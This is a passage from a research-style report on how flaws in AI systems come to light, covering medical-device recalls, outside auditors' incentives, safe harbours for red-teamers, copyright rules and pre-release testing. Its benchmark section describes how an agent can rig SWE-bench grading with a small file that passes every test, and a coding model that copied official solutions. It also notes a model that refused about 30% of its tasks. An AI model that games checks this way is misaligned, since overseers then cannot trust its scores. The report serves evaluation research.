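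Medical databases are more useful because researchers can compare them with the FDA's list of devices. The FDA collects reports of malfunctions and injuries in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report to it, and doctors and others may. Several European regulators publish field safety notices, in which a manufacturer tells customers about a corrective action. Ren and colleagues searched both sources for the 903 devices on their list:

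| Source of report | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 |
| Both | 16 | 8 |
| Neither | 826 | 22 |

By this count, 52 devices had a MAUDE report and 41 had a European notice, although the text of the same paper gives the second number as 39. Neither source records how often people used each device, so the figures cannot give a failure rate per patient. Dubin and colleagues add that MAUDE reports may be inaccurate or incomplete.

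Each source omits most of the devices that appear in another. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 (51%) had no report in either database. Manufacturers had recalled only 15 of the 41 devices with a European notice (37%) and 14 of the 52 with a MAUDE report (27%).

### How selection distorts the count

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 systems, or 10%, have a serious flaw. Outside researchers test 50 systems, mostly ones they already suspect, and find flaws in 30. Separately, user complaints lead to the recall of 33 systems. A reader would put the share of flawed systems at 60% based on the published tests, or at 3.3% based on the recall register.

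Famous cases inflate the count of serious flaws in the same way as the published tests in this example. People discuss the Go programs and the face-analysis services because they failed, and a system that passed a hard test attracts less attention. Recall registers usually make the count too low, because an unexamined system looks the same in them as a sound one.

The register may miss even more problems with software. When a program misses a tumour, the doctor who relied on it may never learn of the mistake, or may think it was their own. A manufacturer can also correct a fault through an ordinary update, and Lee and colleagues counted updates only if the manufacturer had labelled them as recalls.

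Another difference is that most devices on the FDA's list were never claimed to outperform doctors. A manufacturer who uses the 510(k) route only has to show that a device is equivalent to an older one. It is unknown whether systems with superhuman claims have more or fewer flaws than other systems. Their developers may be exaggerating, or they may have built unusually good systems. Such claims also attract testers, so flaws in these systems are probably more likely to be found.

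### Correcting for flaws that nobody found

A simple formula relates the share of systems with a known flaw to the share that really have one:

observed share = true share × chance of detection

The true share of flawed systems is the observed share divided by the chance of detecting a flaw. If a third of flawed devices are recalled, the 6.3% recall rate that Lee and colleagues found implies that about 19% of devices are flawed. The table shows the other estimates with the same correction.

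| Estimate | Observed | If half are detected | If a third are detected | If a quarter are detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone (Ren and colleagues) | 2.1% | 4.2% | 6.3% | 8.4% |
| All AI devices (Ren and colleagues) | 4.8% | 9.5% | 14.3% | 19.0% |
| All AI devices (Lee and colleagues) | 6.3% | 12.6% | 18.9% | 25.3% |
| All AI devices, first five years (Lee and colleagues) | 8.2% | 16.4% | 24.6% | 32.8% |

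No one has measured the chance that a serious flaw is found. The overlaps of 37% and 27% between the recall register and the two databases make a third a reasonable guess, but that could be too low or too high. Some European notices and many MAUDE reports concern minor problems that would never justify a recall, so the register may include more than a third of the serious flaws. But flaws that nobody has noticed appear in none of the three sources, so their number cannot be estimated from the overlaps.

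The correction also counts every recall as equally relevant. Diagnostic or measurement errors were involved in 60% of recall events. If only those events matter for a claim about performance, the estimate drops from 19% to about 11%. This figure is rough because it applies a share of events to a count of devices.

The registers give only a minimum for the share of devices that are flawed, unless one assumes how many flawed devices they miss. If they include at least a quarter of the flawed devices, the true share is between about 5% and 33% for AI medical devices of all kinds, and between about 2% and 8% for software alone. The software range is probably less reliable, because a wrong reading is easier to overlook than a broken machine. In the external validation reviews, 22% to 24% of programs performed much worse at a new site, which suggests that weaknesses are more common in software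 than its recall rate implies.

All these ranges describe medical products and research programs. The data don't support a numerical estimate for systems released with a claim to outperform people.

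## Why outside researchers look for flaws, and what stops them

A flaw comes to light only if somebody has a reason to look for it and a way to test the system. The table lists the people behind the main findings so far and behind two cases described below. "Stated" marks a motive that the finders gave. The other motives are guesses based on the finders' jobs and what they did with their results.

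| Flaw or disputed claim | Finder and employer | Access | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's misplay of rings | Wang and colleagues, some at FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation | Free copy of the program | Support for a research agenda (stated), publication |
| ImageNet's human baseline | Shankar and colleagues, university researchers | Public pictures and models | Publication |
| Microsoft's translation parity | Läubli and colleagues, Toral and colleagues, universities | Translations and ratings that Microsoft released | Testing a claim they doubted (stated), publication |
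| GPT-4's bar exam rank | Martínez, university researcher | Published score charts and the public model | Publication |
| Altered medical questions | Bedi and colleagues, Stanford | Publicly available models | Checking fitness for clinical work (stated), publication |
| Gender classification | Buolamwini at MIT, Gebru at Microsoft | Services on sale | Publication, pressure for corrections |
| False face matches | NIST, a US government agency | Programs that companies submit | Official duty |
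| Rekognition's matches of politicians | ACLU, a civil liberties group | Service on sale | Support for limits on police use |
| Smarturgences' misread X-rays | Shelmerdine and colleagues, a British medical team | The product, run on mock exams | Publication |
| ChatGPT Health's triage advice | Ramaswamy and colleagues, medical researchers | Ordinary use | Publication |
| Waymo cars passing school buses | Austin school district | Its own bus cameras | Duty to protect students |
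| Twitter's biased image cropping | Users, then bounty entrants | Ordinary use, then the code | Cash prizes, recognition |
| Google's chip layouts (disputed) | Academics, and an engineer at a software supplier | Code that Google released | Publication, commercial rivalry |

Publication is a likely reward in nine of the 13 rows, and only the Twitter case involved payment for finding a flaw. Gebru worked for Microsoft, one of the three companies that she and Buolamwini tested, so that audit was only partly an outside one for Microsoft.

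Researchers' motives probably affect which results the public sees. For a researcher who needs to publish, a paper showing that a famous system fails is easier to publish than one showing that an obscure system works. NIST has no such need, and it publishes results for good and bad programs alike.

### Why the Go researchers chose KataGo

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* explains that the researchers chose to attack KataGo because it was the most capable Go program available to the public. They wanted to know whether great skill removes foolish mistakes, which they could not have learned from a weak program's blunders. They also needed unlimited queries, because their attacker took about 500 million training steps to beat KataGo reliably at 4,096 visits. That much training would have been impractical on a service that charged for each move or limited requests.

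KataGo's users had less reason to look for flaws. The Go researchers suggest that the pass attack stayed undiscovered for years because it works only under computer scoring. If it could have won club games, somebody might have found and fixed it much earlier. This explanation is speculative, and it fits the ring attack less well, since that attack works under human rules and players missed it too.

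The researchers also had an agenda to promote. They used the Go results to argue for "fault-tolerant" methods of controlling AI, meaning ones that still work when an AI system can fool the system meant to check it. The article that made this argument also advertised jobs at FAR AI.

Other players have learned the attack and beaten strong programs with it, so this interest is not a reason to doubt it. The interest is a better reason to be cautious about the researchers' wider conclusions. They wrote that it seemed unwise to use AI in any security-critical setting. That is a lot to infer from Go, even with the known attacks on image classifiers that they cite.

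### Twitter's bounty for biased cropping

Software companies have long paid outsiders for reports of security holes, an arrangement called a bug bounty. In 2021 Twitter offered a similar bounty for reports of bias in a program that predicted which part of a picture people would look at, so that Twitter could crop the picture around that part. Twitter had not claimed that the program outperformed people.

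Users had complained in October 2020 that the program treated some groups unfairly, and Twitter's own tests confirmed it. Twitter then accepted bounty entries from 30 July to 6 August 2021 (Twitter, 2021). Entrants could read the program's code, and the five prizes ranged from $500 to $3,500, according to Tech Brew (2021). The prizes totaled $7,000.

The winner used a counterfactual method, which tests how a program's output changes when one feature of the input changes. This showed that the program favoured slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned faces. The second-placed entry showed that it rarely picked out people with white hair in group pictures, and the third showed that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Another prizewinning entry showed that it favoured emojis with lighter skin. Several of these biases were new to Twitter, which acknowledged in *Sharing learnings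 from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* that its earlier work had not covered groups such as older people or people with disabilities.

Twitter spent little on the bounty and risked little by it. In May, two months before inviting entries, it had begun showing ordinary photographs uncropped. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* objected that the cropping program was relatively unimportant and that anyone could already have tested it, if awkwardly, by posting pictures from a dummy account. Twitter did not open the programs that order users' timelines or match users with advertisements.

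It is also unclear how much the prizes contributed. Users had found the original problem without being paid. The new findings may have come from the prize money, the access to the code, the publicity or the deadline, and one contest without a comparison group cannot separate their effects.

In March 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all had bug bounties, but the legal protection that went with such schemes mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Bad medical advice and blunders at Go are not security problems of this kind.

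### Google's chip layouts and their critics

In the dispute over Google's chip-design program, both the developer and a critic have something to gain. Chip designers must place large blocks, such as memory, so that the wiring between them is short and not too crowded. In 2020 Google researchers introduced a program that learns to do this by trial and error. They published it in *Nature* in 2021 and later named it AlphaChip, and they call its layouts superhuman.

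Chung-Kuan Cheng and other academics tested the method in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). As part of this, they built a stronger competitor based on simulated annealing, a much older technique. An annealing program starts with a layout and tries random changes. It keeps the improvements, but also accepts some changes that make the layout worse so that it doesn't get stuck on the first decent one it finds. It accepts these worse changes less and less often as it runs.

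Cheng and colleagues' annealing program could start with the blocks placed in a spiral around the edge of the chip or packed in from a corner. They wrote their own fast code for the search, but used Google's software to calculate the final "proxy cost", a quick estimate of how good a layout is. This was sensible because it ruled out the complaint that they had scored annealing and Google's method differently.

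In November 2024 three of Google's researchers replied. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, made several objections to an earlier version of this work, presented at a conference in 2023:

- The critics did not pre-train the program, meaning that they did not let it practise on other chips first.
- They used half as many graphics processors and a twentieth as many of the processes that collect the program's practice runs.
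- They stopped training before the program had finished improving.
- Their test chips did not resemble modern ones.

The objection about practice is the most serious. If the program owes its claimed performance to practice on earlier chips, a test without that practice doesn't measure that performance. But a company with no old designs would be in much the same position as the critics, so their test is the relevant one for that company.

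The two sides disagree about how much the difference in computing power mattered. Cheng and colleagues expected their smaller set-up to reach about the same final proxy cost as one with 16 processors, based partly on information in Google's released code about reproducing its results. A full-scale run on the same chips could settle this. The complaint about old test chips may also be fair, but outsiders have few new designs to choose from because companies rarely publish them.

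Goldie and colleagues were harsher about Igor Markov, who had published what they call a "meta-analysis" of three papers: Google's, the academics' and an unpublished one. They write that Markov co-wrote the unpublished paper and did not disclose this. If so, readers were entitled to know, because he was weighing his own work as evidence. Markov also worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. His numbers could still be right even if he failed to disclose an interest.

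Google has an interest as well. The reply's three authors all worked there, and the company uses AlphaChip to design its own chips. They cite this use as support for the method. It is good evidence that Google's engineers find the program useful, but not that its layouts beat those of the best human designers or rival software. They also stress that *Nature* had the original paper peer-reviewed, while the conference paper was invited and not reviewed. Reviewers rarely re-run experiments, so peer review is weaker evidence than a successful replication would be.

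The claim remains in dispute. The critics did not report a serious flaw as defined here, because they questioned a comparison rather than identifying a blunder that competent designers would avoid. Anyone with a copy of KataGo can try the Go attack in an evening, but checking the chip comparison takes expensive equipment and specialist knowledge. Readers who lack these have to judge the people involved instead.

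### Terms of service and account bans

KataGo's developer publishes the whole program, but most leading language models are available only through an account that the company can close. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies as of March 2024. The terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the testing that reveals serious failures, such as attempts to get round a model's safety limits.

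Companies did not always enforce these terms, and OpenAI was often lax. But the group knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They describe only one case, that of the artist Reid Southen, who found that Midjourney's image generator reproduced other people's work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without explanation and blocked his card and email address. The suspensions cost him hundreds of dollars because Midjourney gave no refunds. Southen co-wrote the proposal, and the group kept most of the other cases confidential to protect the researchers, so their account doesn't show how common such bans were.

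Midjourney also threatened in its terms that if a user knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

Longpre et al. describe several effects on research, based on informal discussions among themselves and with their colleagues. Some researchers choose milder tests than they would like, such as using text instead of pictures. Others share their results only with close contacts. Much of the work concentrates on Meta's Llama 2, which researchers could run on their own computers, and on OpenAI's models, which were popular and easy to access. If this pattern is general, the number of known flaws in a system depends partly on how easy it is to test.

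The group notes that its sample leaves out everyone who gave up on such research or never began it. The table of finders has the same gap. It includes the tests of ChatGPT Health and the face-analysis services, which needed only ordinary access, but it would omit any study that a ban prevented.

Even a researcher with a secure account may lack the access to do the work well. A company can change a model without announcing it, so that later tests run on a different system. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, but outside researchers cannot freeze a company's online service.

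### Safe harbours for researchers

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies make two voluntary promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is that a company will not sue anyone who tests its system in good faith and follows its published rules for reporting flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is that it will not suspend these testers' accounts, and will restore any it suspends by mistake.

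In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, leave other people's data alone and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Ninety days was long enough for IBM to correct its gender classifier after the Gender Shades audit, but not for Microsoft or Face++.

In 2024, Meta and Anthropic offered legal protection for good-faith security research, but each company alone decided what counted as good faith. A researcher with embarrassing results could hardly rely on that protection. Longpre and colleagues want outsiders involved, either by having universities and non-profit organisations approve researchers in advance or by letting suspended researchers appeal to an independent body. They cite Meta's social media data as a precedent, since the University of Michigan already handled researchers' access to it.

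People with bad intentions might call themselves researchers. The group answers that the legal promise protects only those who can show afterwards that they followed the rules, and that courts could still punish anyone else. This is convincing for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less so for suspensions, because a company has to decide about an account while the suspicious requests are arriving. The group accepts that telling researchers from abusers is the difficult part, and its approval scheme would work only if companies trusted the organisations running it.

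A company's promise also cannot protect anyone from criminal law. In some countries, making certain images is a crime whatever the purpose, and only governments can grant exceptions.

In response to a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety, though some doubt remained about what this covered. In 2025 Longpre and a larger group of researchers proposed a system for outsiders to disclose flaws in AI products, with a standard form for reports and a way to pass them on to every affected developer.

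### The copyright question

American copyright law was another possible obstacle. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years. An existing exemption covered good-faith security research, but it was unclear whether it also covered tests for bias or harmful answers.

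Jonathan Weiss asked the Copyright Office for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. In August 2024, security groups and academics, including Longpre, told officials that it should cover all good-faith research on whether AI systems are trustworthy (Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers, *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4*, 2024). The Justice Department's computer-crime section wrote to stress the value of such research, and NTIA, which advises the Copyright Office on these requests, supported enabling it.

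Groups representing software firms, the makers of disc-protection technology and copyright owners objected that the request was too broad. The disc-protection companies feared it could cover Blu-ray players with AI features. Opponents also said the researchers had not identified any lock they needed to break.

The Office refused the request in October 2024, essentially because it agreed with this last point. Researchers had complained that companies required accounts, limited the number of requests and used filters to block certain questions. The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024) concluded that these problems came from companies' contracts and control of their own platforms. An exemption from Section 1201 would not have removed them. An official told reporters that the decision was not a judgement on the research itself, according to IPWatchdog's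 *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, though on the losing side, called the Office's reasoning good news because it implies that common methods of testing AI do not by themselves violate Section 1201. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties and had supported the request, titled its reaction *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. That description seems fair. Researchers who type awkward questions into a chatbot have less to fear from copyright law than before, but the Office's opinion does not bind a court as a formal exemption would, and the chatbot's operator can still close their accounts.

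Another round is under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office plans to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one concerning the repair of medical devices. On 28 October 2026 it grouped that exemption and the requests for new or wider ones into ten classes. Supporters must submit evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027. In 2024 the Office invited AI researchers to take part in this round if they could show that Section 1201 itself hinders their work. They may not be able to show this, since their main difficulty is with contracts.

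### Researchers who overstate failures

Developers gain from exaggerating what their systems can do, and their critics may gain from exaggerating the failures. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argues that his own field, language technology, often makes its systems sound weaker than they are.

His clearest example starts with a sound experiment. In 2017 Jia and Liang automatically altered the passages in a reading test called SQuAD, in a way that fooled programs but not people. Later systems did much better on the altered passages. The scores below are out of 100 and measure how closely a program's answers overlap with the right ones.

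| System | Year | Ordinary passages | First altered set | Second altered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Yet papers from 2020 still cited the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. Bowman is right that this was misleading, since the number of points lost to errors had halved. But XLNet still scored 20 points lower on the first altered set than on ordinary passages, compared with 42 for ReasoNet.

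Bowman also drew a random sample of ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed language models. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. The typical delay between a model's release and its analysis was nearly three years. A reader who compared these papers with the latest announcements would be comparing the weaknesses of old systems with the successes of new ones. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, while DeBERTa, an easy replacement for it released in 2020, got 96% right.

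Ten papers are a small sample, and Bowman later found a median delay of two years at a second conference. He acknowledges that careful analysis takes time and that using older models makes it easier to reproduce earlier results. A late paper is not misleading if it names the model and the date, but quoting it without those details can mislead readers.

He also complains about test sets made only of questions that a particular system gets wrong. That system scores zero by design, and similar systems will also do badly, however good they are in general. People often disagree about the right answers to such questions, so someone could even build a set on which a careful person would score zero.

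Bowman's remaining example is Bender and Koller's argument that a program trained only on text cannot learn meaning, if meaning is defined as a link between words and the world outside language. He accepts the argument under that definition. But other researchers have cited it as proof that language models must do badly at particular tasks, which it does not show.

The objection to hand-picked questions applies less to the attacks on KataGo. They also involved searching for one program's mistakes, but the search produced a strategy that people can use against other programs, not just a list of one program's errors. Bowman's warning about dates applies more directly, because the attackers beat older networks. Quoting their win rates as facts about the KataGo of 2026 is the mistake he describes.

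Delays also vary more than his sample suggests. The challenges to ChatGPT Health and to GPT-4's bar exam rank both appeared within about two months of release. When the failures of newer systems were overstated, as with ChatGPT Health and the altered medical questions, most of the exaggeration was in headlines.

Bowman thinks researchers overstate failures mainly because hype irritates them, and partly because they hope that stressing a system's limits will discourage harmful uses. He thinks this hope is mistaken, because a customer who sees a system working well will stop believing its critics, even when they are right about the harm. He has no data on whether pessimistic papers lead to more citations or better jobs. He also doesn't excuse exaggeration by developers, and names Microsoft's claim of parity in translation as an especially clear case.

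### What nobody has measured

There appears to be no study of how a prize, a legal promise or the prospect of publication changes the number or kind of flaws that outsiders find. Raji and Buolamwini's second audit of face-analysis services comes closest, but it concerns how quickly companies correct a flaw after someone finds it.

Bounties could supply some of the missing data at little cost. Suppose two teams search the same system separately. One finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. The second team has found a third of its flaws on the first team's list, which suggests that the first team found about a third of all the flaws there are:

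estimated total = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60

Together the teams found 30 different flaws, so about half of all the flaws would still be undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If both teams find mostly the easy ones, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low.

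Twitter had data for such a calculation. It noticed that several entries had identified similar harms, but its account of the results left out the number of entries and how much they overlapped. A company with several comparable products could go further by offering a prize for flaws in a random selection of them and providing only a reporting address for the rest.

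## Tests that search for failures before release

Developers can run most of the searches that outsiders have run, before anyone depends on the system. They can also read the weights, keep the version under test unchanged, and test without the risk of having their accounts suspended. The table lists four kinds of test that need no live users.

| Test | Procedure | Known flaw it might have caught | Main cost |
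|---|---|---|---|
| Attack search | Train or pay an opponent to make the system fail | KataGo's misplay of rings | Computing, wages or prizes |
| Consistency checks | Ask related questions and look for contradictory answers | ChatGPT Health's inconsistent crisis banner | Extra queries |
| Slice and behaviour tests | Score each group of cases and each simple skill separately | Gender classifiers' errors on darker-skinned women | Labels for the slices, time to write tests |
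| Benchmark audits | Try to score well without doing the task, and have experts check the grading | Faulty answer keys in SuperGLUE | Expert reviewers |

There is little published evidence that pre-release tests find flaws sooner than outsiders do, partly because a flaw corrected before release usually leaves no public record.

### Attack search

The developer freezes the version it plans to release and gives an opponent a budget for making that version fail. The opponent can be a program trained for the purpose, as in the KataGo experiments, or people competing for prizes, as in Twitter's bounty. This search can reach situations that a random test would almost never include.

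Reporting how much computing, how many queries or how many hours of paid work the opponent needed, and what access it had, is more informative than reporting whether the system met a pass mark, such as an attacker's win rate below 5%. KataGo's May 2024 network would have met that mark against one existing attacker, but it lost most of its games to another that had been trained further. Suppose an opponent needs $2,000 to find a reliable way to beat one version of a system and $60,000 for the next. Both versions fail, but the second is much harder to exploit. If the opponent finds nothing, the developer can report the opponent's budget, and readers can compare it with what a real attacker might spend.

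Training a program to find a system's failures can take a lot of computation, as the attacks on KataGo showed, but a developer that keeps its old attack programs can retrain them with far less.

Developers can also target their searches better than outsiders can. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested a program that predicts whether a legal case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact in a case rarely changed the prediction. They then used the program's internal weights to find the fact it relied on most. Rewording that fact reversed half of the predictions of "no violation" and 7% of the others. Without the weights, they would have had to find that fact by trial and error.

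DeepMind's attack on its own AlphaZero shows that developers can find weaknesses in their systems this way. But AlphaZero was never a public product, so this is not an example of a developer catching a flaw before customers encountered it.

An attack search also misses failures that its goal does not reward. An opponent trained to win games is not rewarded for exposing a bad habit that never makes the system lose, and it may keep exploiting the first weakness it finds instead of searching for others.

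### Contradictions as evidence of error

The rules of Go decide who won, but nobody can grade a single chess evaluation by a program stronger than every human player, or check a forecast about 2035 today. Fluri and colleagues look for contradictions instead. Their rules have the form

if P(x₁, …, xₙ) holds, then Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) must hold

where f(x) is the system's answer to input x. P is a relation between inputs, such as one question being the opposite of another. Q is a relation that the true answers must then satisfy, such as adding up to 100%. If the answers break Q, at least one of them is wrong, although the test cannot show which.

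Suppose a system gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and, in reply to a separate question, a 60% chance of not winning. A trader could sell the system a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if the candidate wins, and another for 60 cents that pays $1 otherwise. The trader collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whether or not the candidate wins, keeping 10 cents.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure contradictions by a guaranteed profit of this kind, but in a market where prices move as the trader buys. If p is the forecast for an event and q the forecast for its opposite, the profit is

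V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The forecasts 0.5 and 0.6 sum to 1.1 and give V ≈ 0.010. The forecasts 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.9, which is equally far from 1, but they give V ≈ 0.057. The second pair is a worse contradiction because 0.89 implies an 11% chance of the opposite event, eleven times the 1% that the system gave.

### Chess programs

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that plays better than any person, against four rules. The program evaluates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns should not change the evaluation if neither side can castle. Exchanging the two sides' positions should not change the evaluation for the player about to move. Playing the only legal move should not change the evaluation either, and playing the program's recommended move should hardly change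 it.

| Change to the position | Positions | Evaluations more than 0.05 apart | More than 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected, no pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move played | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Sides exchanged | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare and most common on boards without pawns, which hardly ever occur in master games. A contradiction matters to a player only if it leads to a bad move. This happened in one position from a master-level game, where Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a rook move. After the move, its estimate of Black's chances fell to 0% because White could then force checkmate.

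More search reduced the contradictions, but slowly. Leela had 3 to 6.6 times fewer with eight times as much search. Stockfish, another very strong program, also broke all four rules, but *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites later work in which it became much more consistent with deeper search. Some of these failures may therefore reflect too little search more than a lasting gap in the program's chess knowledge.

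Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm instead of choosing positions at random. The algorithm keeps the positions that cause the largest contradictions and varies them. With Leela at 1,600 search steps, 0.05% of random positions produced a difference above 0.5, compared with 0.2% to 0.5% in three runs of the algorithm. The algorithm found fewer small contradictions than random testing. Because results varied between runs, any such search is worth repeating before reporting how much effort it took.

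### Forecasts and later uses

The same researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about future events. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
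| Conditional probabilities satisfy Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

When researchers asked the same question four times, chance variation accounted for less than a fifth of the strong contradictions they had found with reworded questions. In a separate test, GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions from criminal records. For 78 of 1,560 suspects (5%), it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's record had been worse, an inconsistency that a court could recognize without knowing the right decision.

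These models are old, and nobody claimed that they forecast better than people, but contradictions persist in newer and more accurate systems. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, describe the best forecasting systems as competitive with expert forecasters, but found that one built on GPT-5.1 still broke basic rules of probability. They trained a second, smaller model to read the forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions and revise the probabilities together. The table compares this with other methods. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 or 0), so a reduction is an improvement.

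| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums that should equal 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained second model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Mathematical adjustment to remove contradictions | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without extra training | +4.0% | −100% |

The last row shows that a method can remove every contradiction and still make the forecasts less accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question would also pass several consistency checks while being useless. Paleka and colleagues nevertheless found that less consistent forecasters were usually less accurate, though the relationship depended on the check. The correlation reached 0.92 for one check on conditional probabilities, but for the check on opposites it was −0.36 on questions drawn from news articles.

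Consistency results also depend on whether a tester asks related questions together or separately. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two consistency measures, which compare the probabilities a model gives to different outcomes of the same event. A model can easily make these probabilities consistent when it is given the outcomes together, but the GPT-5.1 system answered each related question separately.

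Hu and colleagues applied the chess rules to six language models from 2025. In one test, they asked each model to evaluate 500 boards without pawns, before and after turning them by 180 degrees. No model's two evaluations were within three pawns' worth of each other for more than 10.6% of the pairs. The models often refused to evaluate the turned board, and in 818 refusals they falsely claimed that one side had more than one king. Refusals need to be reported alongside average error, which can otherwise be based on very few pairs. DeepSeek's covered only 32, because the calculation left out refusals and claims of forced checkmate. Most of the six models ran without step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not apply to versions that reason.

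Consistency checks are among the easiest of these tests to run. A check of opposites needs only one more query per question, and language models can write many of the variants, although people should confirm that a reworded question still means the same thing. The checks miss any error that a system makes consistently. For example, a chess program that undervalues knights in every position would pass all four checks used on Leela.

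### Slices and simple skills

Behaviour tests use questions whose right answers are easy to state. CheckList, a method for testing language software that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, borrows this idea from ordinary software testing. The tester lists the skills a program needs, such as understanding negation, and writes up to three kinds of test for each:

- A minimum functionality test checks a simple case. A program that rates opinions should call "The food was not good" negative.
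- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing one person's name with another.
- A directional test makes a change with a known effect. Adding a complaint to a review should not make its rating more positive.

CheckList uses templates to turn each test idea into hundreds of sentences, so the tester gets a failure rate for each skill instead of a few anecdotes. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it with the Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment-analysis program, which the team had already tested extensively. In about five hours, the team found new faults that it could act on. In a second study, people using CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many faults.

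This is some of the best evidence that a developer's staff can find flaws in their own system with a structured search. But the program was already on sale, and the study did not compare the team with outside testers.

In slice reporting, the developer gives the error rate on the worst slice of the test cases alongside the average, with the number of cases in each. This requires no new test questions if the cases are already labelled by slice. Microsoft could have reported its gender classifier's results this way if it had tested the classifier on a balanced set of portraits.

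The worst of many small slices will look bad by chance. Suppose a system has a true error rate of 5% on each of 20 slices, and the developer tests 50 cases from each. More than half the time, the worst slice will show an error rate of 12% or higher. This is another reason to choose slices in advance and retest a suspicious one on fresh cases.

Both methods work only if someone thinks of the right skill or group to test. Before 2022, a Go player writing such tests would probably have included ladders and life-and-death problems, but not large rings of stones.

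### Benchmarks that a program can pass without doing the task

Tests before release can also give misleading results when the benchmark is faulty. The risk is greatest with agent benchmarks, in which a language model does a task with software, such as repairing a program or using a website, and another program grades the result.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a tool called BenchJack that attacks the benchmark instead of the model. A coding agent works out how the benchmark grades answers, searches for known types of weakness, and then writes a program designed to get the highest score without solving anything, using only what a model could do during a normal run. Across ten popular benchmarks, BenchJack reported 219 flaws, and it achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks.

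One of the nine was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The benchmark runs its tests in the same environment as the code a model submits. A model can therefore add a nine-line file that the testing program loads automatically, and this file changes every result to a pass.

The 219 flaws vary in severity, and many affect only one task. The possibility of cheating also does not mean that published scores came from it, though some did. Wang, Li and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developer claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official solution from the project's history.

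Other researchers have checked graders by running them on answers known to be right or wrong. *Veritas* (2026) reports the following faults:

| Benchmark | Tasks checked | Tasks with a confirmed fault | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 (33%) | Accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 (34%) | Gives full marks to a solution with a piece missing |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 (14%) | Gives different verdicts on the same answer |
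| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 (9%) | Accepts a corrupted output |

Repeating a test does not help if the fault is in its tools. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a clinical benchmark in which the software reports that it has updated a patient's record when it has changed nothing. The grader then accepts that message as proof of success. The paper's audit of four benchmarks confirmed seven faults in 34 tools, but the official solutions never reach some of these faults, which may never have affected a score.

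Reading records of the model's actions can reveal other problems. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute examined 6,390 such records and found a model that had refused about 30% of its tasks. Someone who saw only the score would have mistaken those refusals for a lack of ability.

### OpenAI's audits of two coding tests

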